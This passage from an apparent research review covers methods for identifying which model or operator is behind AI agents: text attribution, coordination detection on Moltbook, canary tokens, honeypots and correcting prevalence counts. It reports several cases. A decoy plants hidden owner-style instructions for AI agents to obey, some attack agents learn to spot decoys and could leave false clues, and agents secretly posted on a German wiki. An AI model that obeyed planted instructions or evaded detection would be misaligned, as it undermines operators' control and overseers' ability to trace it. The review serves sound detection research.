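Text seems to depend less on the harness than clicks do. Pasquini and colleagues had agents write short work documents, such as records of planned changes. In two set-ups, the text alone was enough to identify which of 15 models wrote it in 45% and 54% of runs. Accuracy fell by only 3 or 4 percentage points when the harness was absent from the training data.

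All of these classifiers chose from a list. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which model had written a text, without giving them a list. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate of the five, named the right developer for 60% of texts, the right model family for 41% and the exact model for 11%.

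Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on the largest developers, correctly attributing 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That figure is recall, and its precision for those developers could be much lower. Of every 100 texts in the test, about 38 came from those three developers and about 62 from the other eight. Opus 5.5 named the wrong developer for about 50 of those 62. If all those wrong answers were Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, its precision for the three would be only about 43%. A field study that relied on such answers could greatly overstate how many agents run on the three developers' models.

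### System prompts, fine-tuning and distillation

An operator's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) can disguise a model or make one model look like two. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists system prompts among the things that disturb fingerprints, with the randomness settings used to generate text and gradual changes in the model.

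White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, ran six models under 40 different system prompts and identified the model from a few turns of conversation with 98% accuracy. They used their own agent to steer the conversations, which a field study could not do. They separated training prompts from test prompts only for a different task, so the 98% figure probably includes results on prompts that were also used in training. A second classifier could also detect, with partial success, whether two conversations came from the same prompt.

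Changing an agent's instructions can make a classifier much less accurate. Lugoloobi and colleagues told four models to follow a fixed shopping procedure, which was to make one short search and open the results in order. The macro F1 of a classifier trained on visits under the original instructions fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on the new visits raised it to 0.96, so the models still behaved differently from one another, but in ways the old classifier had not learned. In field data, an operator can change a prompt at any time, and outside observers will have no labelled examples of the new behaviour to retrain on.

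Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the model itself. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems at varying strengths. The stronger the fine-tuning, the more easily a classifier could tell the altered model from the original. However, versions of the Llama model fine-tuned at neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable. A heavily fine-tuned model may therefore no longer resemble its published base, and two slightly different versions may be hard to tell apart.

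Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, further complicates attribution. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish three distilled models from their teachers with 75% to almost 100% accuracy, because their classifier had examples of both. Without such examples, a distilled model can be mistaken for its teacher. In the test by Desai and colleagues, the three best models attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. Oderinwale found a similar resemblance in behaviour: the distance between a distilled coding model and its teacher was only 0.25.

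### What a new release does to a classifier

A trained classifier can at best label a newly released model as unknown, and may misidentify it as an older one. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports that existing methods for attributing text often lose accuracy on later versions of the same model families.

Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer instead. The developer can remain recognisable, at least for the largest companies, since Opus 5.5 still identified the developer of two models released after it. However, Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot but mistook nearly all texts by Kimi K3 for Claude's.

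In a study that runs for months, this can create a false trend. If a popular product moves to a new model in March, the classifier may keep identifying the product's model as the old one, or may show a sudden increase in an unrelated model that writes in a similar way.

Lugoloobi and colleagues could retrain their classifier on existing data in about three seconds, but collecting the visits took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models they reached through paid services. Researchers would have to repeat the collection for each new model in each harness. Saving examples while a model is available is also wise, because nobody can collect more after its developer withdraws it.

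### Which label to report

Researchers can justify reporting an exact model version when it appears in a log, as it does in Claude Code's commit lines, provided that nobody has edited the line. Behaviour or text alone is rarely enough. To infer the version from either, a researcher would need to test the classifier on the same harness and kind of task as in the field data, with the version's close relatives among the candidates and some models that the classifier had never seen.

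The evidence can often support only a model family or developer, and even then the study should report the precision for each name. Where distilled models may be present, "Claude or a model that writes like Claude" is a more accurate label than "Claude". Agents that use several models need a separate label for each action, if the log allows it. The LIDAR evaluation did not include such agents.

Researchers should treat "unknown" as an ordinary result and report its share alongside those of the named models. Suppose that half of 1,000 agents run on models missing from the reference set, and that LIDAR performs as well as it did in mini-swe-agent. It would correctly name about 365 of the 500 agents on known models and give false names to about 62 of the 500 on unknown ones. At least one in seven names would be wrong, and more if LIDAR also confused known models with each other. Without the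 "unknown" option, all 500 agents on unknown models would get false names, so at least half of all the names would be wrong.

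## Do two agents share an operator or a developer?

Even when researchers cannot name an agent's source, they may be able to tell whether two agents have the same one. The two may share an operator, an agent developer (as copies of one product do) or a model developer.

Two agents often share a model developer, an agent developer or an operator without sharing the other two. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, supports only OpenAI models, according to Staufer and colleagues. A Breeze agent therefore has the same model developer as ChatGPT Agent but a different agent developer, and its operator is the business that set it up. Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so unrelated products will often share a model developer. Nine of the index's 30 agents let users choose the model provider, so two copies of the same product can run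 on different companies' models.

Network fingerprints can mislead researchers about whether two agents share a developer or a model. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the Claude and Gemini agents had almost identical network signatures, although they came from different companies and ran on different models. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on GPT-5.4-mini, but the classifier could still tell them apart from their traffic.

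| Evidence | Relation it mainly bears on | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same registered owner | Operator | The owner registered agents for other people |
| Same signing key | Agent developer or hosting service | One service signs for many customers |
| Same network address | Operator | A common cloud host |
| Synchronised timing | Operator | A default schedule, or a reaction to the same event |
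| Repeated text | Operator | A shared template or a prompt from the platform |
| Similar network or browser fingerprint | Agent developer | A common browser or automation tool |
| Similar choices or writing style | Model developer | Similar instructions, or models that resemble each other |

Ownership records and signing keys are the most direct evidence, but few researchers have them. Most studies rely on timing and text.

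### The four heavy commenters on Moltbook

Four accounts are the best-documented case of apparent common control on Moltbook. They wrote 32% of the comments Li collected up to 5 February 2026. Li found 877 posts with comments from at least two of the four. The median gap between those comments was 12 seconds, and about three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li calls the coordination "sub-second" in the abstract, but reports gaps that short only for a later period, shortly before the accounts stopped.

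Nearly all of the agents' activity fell on 5 February, when they posted about 118,000 comments. That is more than one per second, so software must have done the posting. But two unrelated scripts watching the same feed of new posts could also comment close together in time.

The accounts' response times make that less likely. On average, they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If two scripts each waited an independent, exponentially distributed time with that average, half of the gaps between their comments would be longer than about eight minutes. Gaps of 12 seconds suggest that one program went through a list of posts and commented from each account in turn. The calculation is rough, since a few long delays could have raised the average. Comparing the gaps between other very active accounts would be a better check, but Li does not report them.

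The shared date is weaker evidence, because Moltbook told agents to check in much more often from that same day, which could have led several operators to increase their activity at once. Another account, which Li does not link to the four, wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours on 5 February.

Li doubted that the four heavy commenters shared a single operator because their comments were so varied. On a scale where higher numbers mean more similar text, two comments by the same heavy commenter averaged 0.157, compared with 0.258 for an ordinary account. Comments by two different heavy commenters averaged 0.160, so you can predict almost nothing about a comment's text from which of the four accounts wrote it. These results would also fit a single program that gave all four accounts the same varied set of prompts.

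*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists the four highest-scoring posts from Moltbook's first nine days. Three of the four heavy commenters each wrote one of these posts, with titles about awakening or autonomy. Each post had more than 580,000 upvotes, although the dataset contains only 27,269 agents, so someone had probably exploited a flaw in the voting system. Common control would explain why all three accounts benefited, but another agent had published working code for such an exploit on Moltbook, and several operators could have used it.

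The combined evidence makes it likely that one program controlled the four accounts on 5 February. It does not show whether one person or a group ran that program, which model wrote the comments, or whether a model chose where to post them.

Zhang and colleagues also searched the whole platform for signs of shared operators, such as duplicate text, similar names and overlapping activity. They found at least one sign for 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, and concluded that nearly one agent in seven belongs to a coordinated campaign. That conclusion is too strong. Their largest case is an identical command for creating a cryptocurrency token, which appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The command probably has to follow a fixed format, so unrelated owners who wanted the token would have posted the same text. Templates were also common on Moltbook, accounting for about a third of all messages in an early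 study cited by Li.

### How studies link accounts

Researchers who study influence campaigns have long had to find groups of accounts under common direction. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a widely used method:

1. Choose a trace that independent accounts would rarely share, such as the same images or the same sequence of hashtags.
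2. Record which accounts left which traces, and drop accounts with too little activity.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, usually with less weight on popular items, and link the most similar pairs.
4. Treat every connected set of accounts as a group.

The threshold in step 3 is mostly a matter of judgement. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 1% of links for shared images and the top 0.5% for shared retweets. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the top 1 in 100,000, and three of its five kinds of evidence then produced no links. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) explains that studies have tended to choose strict thresholds because they often lack ground truth. A strict threshold excludes more independent accounts but misses some coordinated ones.

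The same percentage cutoff can also correspond to very different levels of similarity. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), the top 1% of links began at a similarity of 0.48 in one case and 0.86 in another. A fixed similarity threshold avoids this, but the value chosen can affect the groups' relative sizes. When *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, the Conservative group grew much more than the others.

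Comparing two accounts' similarity with what chance would produce is better than applying a fixed threshold. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) in effect shuffled hashtags, links and retweets among accounts while preserving how active each account was and how popular each item was. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed threshold would treat them alike. But chance produced that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

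This correction doesn't solve the whole problem. When Silva and colleagues combined all the evidence to rank accounts, their best method averaged an AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations. The AUC for individual operations ranged from 0.34 (worse than guessing) to 1.00.

The result also depends on what counts as chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four definitions on 26 known influence operations. One definition allowed for accounts that react at the same time to the same viral item, and under it half of the networks showed no measurable sign of coordination. (Part of the reason is that the data included only a sample of ordinary accounts, so many items had just two users.)

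Iannucci and colleagues also found unusually dense groups of accounts in nearly every network, whether or not those groups matched the real operation. When they combined seven kinds of action, the median precision of the groups was between 4% and 22%, depending on how they defined chance. A tight cluster of accounts by itself is therefore weak evidence of common control.

### Where false links come from

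Unrelated accounts can look linked because they use the same software. Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news sites produce identical messages from unrelated people. The largest group they linked by hashtags on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through an app that sent messages about gun deaths to President Trump for its users. These accounts used the same tool and supported the same cause, but they may have had different operators. Copies of one AI agent product could also look linked because they share software.

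Shared topics can also be mistaken for coordination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported that thirteen states had deliberately coordinated their influence campaigns. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) added ordinary accounts that used related hashtags for comparison and found the similarities between states too weak to count as signs of coordination. Comparison accounts were available for only some of the operations, so this finding applies only to those.

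On Moltbook, reacting to the same post at about the same time is weak evidence that two agents share an operator or developer. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, link agents when enough of them act on the same post or comment within a set number of minutes. But Zhang and colleagues found that 90% of posts received their first reply within a minute, so unrelated agents could easily meet this condition. Mukherjee and colleagues describe their labels as weak and note that coordination need not be malicious.

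### The base rate for pairs

Before considering any similarity, a researcher should know how often two random agents share a source. Suppose that three model developers account for 50%, 30% and 20% of agents. The chance that two random agents have the same model developer is:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38%

In 38% of pairs, both agents use models from the same developer. Finding several such pairs is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't indicate whether their operators know each other.

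The likelihood ratio measures how much a similarity changes this starting point. It is the share of same-source pairs that show the similarity divided by the share of other pairs that do. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If 60% of same-developer pairs and 40% of other pairs post at similar times, the ratio is 1.5. Similar posting times then raise the odds of a shared developer from 38:62 to 57:62, which increases the probability only from 38% to 48%.

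Shared operators are much rarer than shared developers, so the evidence has to be far stronger. Suppose 1,000 operators have three accounts each. A random pair of accounts has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of sharing an operator. If the pair shows a similarity that is 100 times as common among same-operator pairs as among others, the probability that they share an operator is still only about 6%.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about 87%. But independence is hard to establish. For example, identical text and close timing may both come from one template that a platform sends to every agent at the same hour. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would then count the same cause twice.

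A search across many agents also turns up some closely matched pairs by chance. Zhang and colleagues report 160 pairs of agents whose periods of activity overlapped closely, but their 27,269 agents form about 372 million pairs. Many agents were also active during the same American and European working hours.

### How one link merges two groups

False links cause more errors when a study treats every connected set of accounts as one group. Suppose two operators have 100 accounts each, and a method has correctly linked each operator's accounts. One false link between the two groups merges them into a single group of 200. The study would then conclude that 19,900 pairs of accounts share an operator, and it would be wrong about 10,000 of them.

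A false link between the two groups is hard to avoid because there are 10,000 possible pairs between them. Even if the method falsely links only one pair in 10,000, the chance of at least one false link is about 63%, assuming errors are independent.

Pacheco and colleagues faced a similar uncertainty with accounts that had used the same usernames at different times. Their largest connected group had 722 accounts, which an algorithm that finds densely linked parts divided into 13 smaller groups. They suspected that these were separate campaigns by the same people but left the question open. Researchers can reduce the risk of false mergers by requiring several links before combining two groups and by manually checking any link that joins large groups.

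### Similar behaviour without communication

Agents that share a model can behave alike without any contact. If ten Moltbook agents repeat the same false claim, they may have copied one another or made the same mistake separately.

This effect can be strong in forecasting experiments. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors by agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. By the usual formula for effective sample size, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The study used Mistral, GLM and Llama models, so the correlation may differ for the models behind most commercial agents.

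Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Two agents could therefore make the same unusual error even if they have different operators, agent developers and model developers.

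Multiple-choice tests show the same pattern across many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Part of the excess arises because some questions have a tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using other models' errors on each question as the baseline. Across 38 more recent models, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, even when their writing had the least in common.

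Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, or roughly 62% against 60%. One shared wrong answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, which would raise the 38% in the earlier example to 39%. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so shared errors may become even less useful for attribution as models improve.

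A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Agreement that close suggests a common underlying model, which the company names would not reveal. But it would not show that two agents built on those models had the same operator or had ever communicated.

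To look for communication, a researcher can first check whether one agent could have seen what the other did before acting itself. If so, the researcher can then measure how often agents on the same model behave alike when they see the same material but have no contact. Privately running separate copies of the model on that material, with a similar harness and instructions, would give an estimate without disturbing the platform. If the separate copies agree 60% of the time and the agents in the field agree 65% of the time, communication may explain the extra 5 points but not the other 60.

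## Where can a study get true labels to test its method?

To measure a false positive rate or estimate how often unrelated accounts look alike, researchers need cases whose true status they already know. This ground truth is the weakest part of most field studies of AI agents. Researchers can reuse a classifier from another study, but they have to establish themselves who was behind the visits and accounts in their own data.

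People cannot reliably supply these labels by eye. In Dawkins and colleagues' experiment with generated tweets, human readers were right only 61% of the time. Two readers may also agree on a wrong label because they share a false assumption, such as that only agents write long commit messages.

Self-declaration is an easy source of labels, but it covers only the agents that declare themselves. A classifier that found every declared agent and no undeclared ones would have a measured recall of 100%. Some declarations are also false. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one week from attackers who used the name of a popular consumer agent while testing stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that the security company Cequence counted across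 five industries that week. If a researcher pooled the two groups and trusted the names, about 60% of the "agent" labels would be wrong.

Better labels come from six main sources, each with its own errors.

| Source of labels | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents the researchers send | The product and task behind each visit | The researchers choose the agents, tasks and computers |
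| Unique pages and tokens | That a system received the content shown to one visitor | The system may have got it through another company's crawler |
| Decoy servers | That a visitor read some text and acted on it | Agents may ignore the text or recognise the decoy |
| Platform ownership records | Which accounts share an owner | The owner may be writing the posts |
| Developers' logs | Which model produced an action | The developer decides what to release |
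| Surveys of operators | What operators report running | Operators with something to hide may not answer |

### Agents that researchers send

Researchers get the cleanest labels from agents they run themselves. Wang and colleagues tested seven browsing agents and gave each visitor a page address with its own random 10-character code. The server returned an error for any other address, which kept stray crawlers out of the data.

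These labels are accurate, but they cover a narrow set of agents. Wang and colleagues left out Google's Project Mariner because it could not complete their tasks, although a real site would also receive visits from agents that fail. Products also change, sometimes without a visible version number. Fayolle and colleagues could not find a version number for one of their agents, so they reported the test dates instead.

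Researchers can make such a test more realistic by sending known agents to the site under study while it receives its usual traffic. This would measure recall for those agents on that site, but recall could differ for other operators' agents, which would still have different prompts and settings.

### Canary tokens

Unique content can also help to label systems that the researchers do not run. A canary token is a string that a website shows to only one visitor. Anyone who repeats it later probably got it, directly or indirectly, from that visit. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used this idea to find out which web fetchers supply pages to chatbots:

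1. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks in the text for details such as a hometown or a product name.
2. When a visitor arrived, the server filled the blanks with random values and recorded them. It treated all visits with the same user-agent string and network as one visitor, who always saw the same values.
3. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about each person or company, then asked whether other versions of the website existed.
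4. They searched the answers for the recorded values and linked a chatbot to a visitor if they found at least two of that visitor's values.

For example, ChatGPT replied that an invented painter had grown up in "Larrymouth" and lived in "South Daisy". If the server showed both names only to OpenAI's search crawler, the answer must have used text the crawler collected on that visit.

The rule requires two values because one match could easily be a coincidence. Each site had 592 visitors on average, and the smallest pool of values had 4,761 possibilities. A value picked at random from that pool would match some visitor about 12% of the time, but a second would match the same visitor only about one time in 4,761. Seiden and colleagues also discarded 928 of the 2,325 values found in the first round. Most of these were numbers that a chatbot might produce anyway, such as the year 2024 in a remark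 about its training data.

The method linked 18 of the 22 chatbots to fetchers, while the other four returned nothing from the sites. Ten of the links were to fetchers that the chatbots' developers had publicly declared, which suggests that the method is sound. It also exposed undeclared fetchers, as ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar repeated text that the sites had shown to visitors with the user-agent strings of ordinary browsers. Kimi's answers matched eight different browser names.

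Six chatbots, including Perplexity and Grok, also repeated text shown to Googlebot, although their developers had not publicly documented this. Those Googlebot visits came from Google's network, so it would be wrong to label them as Perplexity's. The chatbots had probably used Google's search results.

The timing of a fetch can also be unclear, because 12 of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content after the researchers took half of the sites offline and told crawlers to stay away from the rest. The labels apply to a user-agent string on a network, which several systems or people could share. A fetcher that collects pages for a chatbot is also not necessarily an AI agent.

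### Decoy servers

Decoy servers, or honeypots, have no legitimate users, so anyone who connects is suspicious. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to find out which attackers were AI agents. Their decoys accepted remote logins and displayed text with hidden instructions. One message was worded as a request from the agent's owner to enter the command "cat8193" before continuing the task.

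A simple script would not understand the request. A person might comply, but would need several seconds to read it and type a reply. The researchers' test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. The study counted a visitor that complied as a potential agent, and one that also replied quickly as a confirmed agent.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the same project, reports slightly lower totals, with seven potential agents and one confirmed. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 14 potential and three confirmed agents in 16.6 million attempts. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) also report 14 potential and three confirmed agents, but in more than 21 million attempts, or about one confirmed agent per seven million.

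This is a poor estimate of the share of attackers that are agents, because most visitors have little chance to show whether they are agents. Help Net Security's *Non-interactive SSH attacks dominate after login* (2026) describes eleven similar decoys, where 99.23% of 177,622 logged-in sessions ran one command and left. The 14 potential agents also came from only seven addresses, so they may have had fewer than 14 operators.

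The labels can be wrong in both directions. Reworr and Volkov think one visitor who obeyed the hidden instructions was probably a person, because the visitor often took more than 10 seconds between commands. The method also misses agents that ignore the instructions. The 1.7-second limit came from tests with GPT-4o, so an agent whose model reasons for longer could remain unconfirmed.

More recent agents may be harder to catch this way. Direct instructions failed all eight times when the security company NebuSec tested them on ARTEX, a tool that attacks websites with AI agents, according to @IT's Japanese news report *ARTEXを3分で陥落*. Agents can also learn to spot decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised common decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time when it didn't. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that such an agent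 could deliberately leave false clues.

Pasquini and colleagues built their own decoys, which need no hidden instructions. One releases a password only after the visitor writes a record of a planned change. In tests with the researchers' own agents, the system identified the right model out of 15 at least 90% of the time. But it infers the model from what the agent writes or declares, so a researcher who used its answers as ground truth would be testing one method against the inferences of another.

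The security company Symantec got a firmer label from a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI model server. An attacker's agent tried to use the decoy as its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that Symantec captured the agent's full instructions, including about 74 tools. This is direct evidence of an AI agent, but it labels only one agent among more than 127,000 requests.

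### Records held by platforms, developers and operators

Platforms often have login and payment records that outsiders never see, and they can use these to link accounts to an owner. They can also sometimes label a whole group of visits from an outside event. Help Net Security describes a stream of requests to a telecom company that looked like they came from an ordinary desktop browser. When a new version of the browser came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but this traffic went from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. One operator had probably updated many cloud browsers at once. That is good evidence of automation for the group, but not for any single visit. (The Moltbook shutdown was a less useful event because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.)

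Developers' logs can settle attributions that outside researchers can't. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's internal data and called their explanation a "best guess". Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

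Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites but have not linked most of the new sites to a company. A dataset of developer-confirmed cases would therefore contain mostly incidents that attracted publicity. It would also omit models that people run on their own computers, because the developers have no logs of that use.

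Surveys can reach operators whose agents leave no identifying mark, but people who break a platform's rules have a reason not to answer truthfully. Others may not know which model their product uses. Researchers could get better evidence by asking volunteers to share session logs from their agent's harness, then matching the logged actions to the platform's records by time.

### Consent, privacy and platform terms

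Ethics and privacy rules limit which labels researchers can collect and share. Wang and colleagues got approval from their university's ethics board to record students' sessions, and they replaced the students' IP addresses with codes before storing them. This protects the students, but it also prevents anyone from using the data to test a method that relies on network addresses.

The data from collusion.wiki leave out ordinary users' posts for privacy reasons. Other researchers can use the data to test whether a method finds these agents, but not to measure how often it wrongly flags people.

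A platform's terms may forbid automated accounts or bulk copying, which could prevent researchers from placing known agents there. Agents that post also affect people who never agreed to take part, as the undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView did.

Some decoys raise legal problems. NebuSec used public decoys to confirm five sessions by attack agents in November 2026, but did so by running code on the systems that hosted the agents. Pasquini and colleagues say such methods are not generally usable because they can count as hacking back.

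### Which cases to check

Even with a good source of labels, researchers usually have to choose which cases to check. A simple random sample represents the whole platform but contains few agents when agents are rare. If 1% of actors are agents, a sample of 500 would include about five.

A score-stratified sample is more efficient than a simple random sample. The researcher divides actors into bands by classifier score, checks a random sample from each band, and weights the results by band size. Suppose a classifier flags 600 of 10,000 actors. The researcher checks 200 flagged actors and finds 60 agents, then checks 400 unflagged actors and finds two. Scaled up to all 10,000 actors, these results give an estimated 180 agents among the flagged actors and 47 among the rest, so recall is about 79%. The researcher can use that figure to correct a count of agents. Checking only flagged actors would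 not have shown how many agents the classifier missed.

The recall estimate is still rough because it depends heavily on two cases. With 95% confidence, the unflagged group contains between about 6 and 168 agents, which puts recall between 52% and 97%. Checking more actors just below the threshold helps because missed agents are likely to be there. The lowest band also needs checks because a classifier may give a very low score to an agent unlike any in its training data. Whoever assigns the labels should not see the scores, which could influence borderline decisions.

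Labels should also come from the platform and month under study. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that six new types of agent appeared in Cequence's data between 25 September and 7 October. In its first 30 days, one of them, Meta's Muse, made 40% of all agent visits that involved actions such as signing in or buying. A test with labels from August could not show whether a method recognises Muse.

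### When a check finds no errors

The 3/n limit used earlier for tests with no errors comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a researcher checks 300 non-agents and finds that the method flagged none of them. If the true false positive rate is F, the chance of this result is (1 − F)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of F that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − F)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so F = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

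On a site with 100 agents among 10,000 actors, a method with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 99 non-agents. Even if it caught all 100 agents, only about half of its flags would be correct.

Measuring precision takes far fewer checks if the study samples the flagged actors directly. If 90 out of 100 randomly chosen flagged actors turn out to be agents, precision is about 90%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But this requires true labels for actors that the researchers did not send themselves, which usually only the platform, the developer or the operator can provide.

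## How can a count of agents be corrected for labelling errors?

A study that simply reports the share of accounts a classifier flags can get the count wrong. Many researchers used one such classifier, Botometer, to count bots on Twitter. It gives each account a score from 0 to 1, and a study using it counts every account above some threshold as a bot. *Botometer 101*, by the tool's makers Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), reports an AUC of 0.99 on accounts like those in the training data, but warns that the tool does worse on inactive accounts, languages other than English and new kinds of behaviour.

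### How a threshold can decide the result

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that anyone who picks a threshold has already assumed an answer. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible labels an account as a bot when:

p × (chance that a bot looks like this) > (1 − p) × (chance that a person looks like this)

The rarer bots are, the stronger the evidence has to be, so the best threshold depends on the prevalence of bots, p, which is the number the study is trying to find. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, Botometer's ordinary score in effect uses a p of about 50%, while a more cautious score uses 15%. The 15% figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, and nobody had checked it by hand.

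An earlier study reported that 9.9% of the followers of seven German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded 521,991 of the parties' follower accounts in May 2019 and applied the same Botometer threshold, 0.76. Botometer now flagged 51.8% of them. At the more common threshold of 0.5, it would have flagged 67%.

They then sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and examined every 2,500th by hand, 109 accounts in total. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years. In a second check of 121 accounts that a study of vaccine posts had counted as bots, 116 turned out to be people and five were harmless automated accounts.

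Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), including two of Botometer's makers, replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that Gallwitz and Kreil studied different accounts from the original German study, inspected only 0.04% of them and ignored suspended accounts. They also object to Gallwitz and Kreil's definition of a bot, which treats people who cross-posted through an app as human, because they count any partly automated account as a bot.

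The objection about sample size is weak, because the precision of an estimate depends on how many accounts someone checks and hardly at all on their share of the total. The definition matters more, but changing it doesn't make the original figures accurate. In the German sample, Gallwitz and Kreil describe at least eight accounts that had posted through apps or other platforms, and counting those eight as bots would make only 7% of the flags correct. In the vaccine sample, they could not examine 11 accounts that no longer existed. If all 11 had been bots, 12% of the flags would have been correct.

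Gallwitz and Kreil also go too far when they say that the best guess for the number of bots among the German followers is zero. Finding none in 109 accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,000, being bots. They also checked no accounts that Botometer had rated as human. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had independently found that Botometer's scores were imprecise, especially in other languages, and varied over time. Cresci and colleagues themselves recommend checking a sample by hand and testing several thresholds.

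The argument about thresholds is sound for raw counts, but a researcher who knows how often a classifier errs at a given threshold can correct the count and still use the classifier to measure prevalence.

### The standard correction

Let q be the share of actors that a method flags. As before, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. The flagged actors are the agents that the method catches plus the non-agents that it wrongly flags:

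q = pT + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − F) / (T − F)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. It works at any threshold, provided that T, F and q all come from the same one. Lowering the threshold raises all three, but the estimate of p should stay about the same. If the estimate changes a lot between thresholds, at least one of the error rates is probably wrong.

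The commit classifier that Horikawa and colleagues tested in October 2026 provides a worked example. The best version had a true positive rate of 49.7%. Its precision and the share of agents in the data imply that it flagged 8.83% of commits and had a false positive rate of 6.27%. The correction gives:

p = (8.83 − 6.27) / (49.7 − 6.27) = 5.9%

This matches the share of commits with an agent's signature, but only because T and F come from the same commits as q. In practice, one would estimate the error rates from these commits and apply them to others.

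The estimate is very sensitive to F. With the same flagged share and T, a false positive rate of 5% would give a prevalence of 8.6%, and a rate of 8% would give 2.0%. Errors in T matter less here. Changing T to 40% would give 7.6%, and changing it to 60% would give 4.8%.

Researchers also need to check how a source defines "false positive rate". *Botometer 101* uses the term for the share of flagged accounts that are human, which is 10% at the threshold it describes. That number is 1 minus precision, so using it as F in the formula would be a serious mistake. At the 15% prevalence assumed by the more cautious score, a precision of 90% implies an F below 2%.

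The error rates and the flagged share must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model as a checker of other agents' mistakes. It measured the checker's recall over types of mistake but set out to estimate a rate per conversational turn, so it treats its corrected figures as illustrations. A study of coding agents would have the same problem if it measured T on pull requests and q on commits.

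### Negative estimates and margins of error

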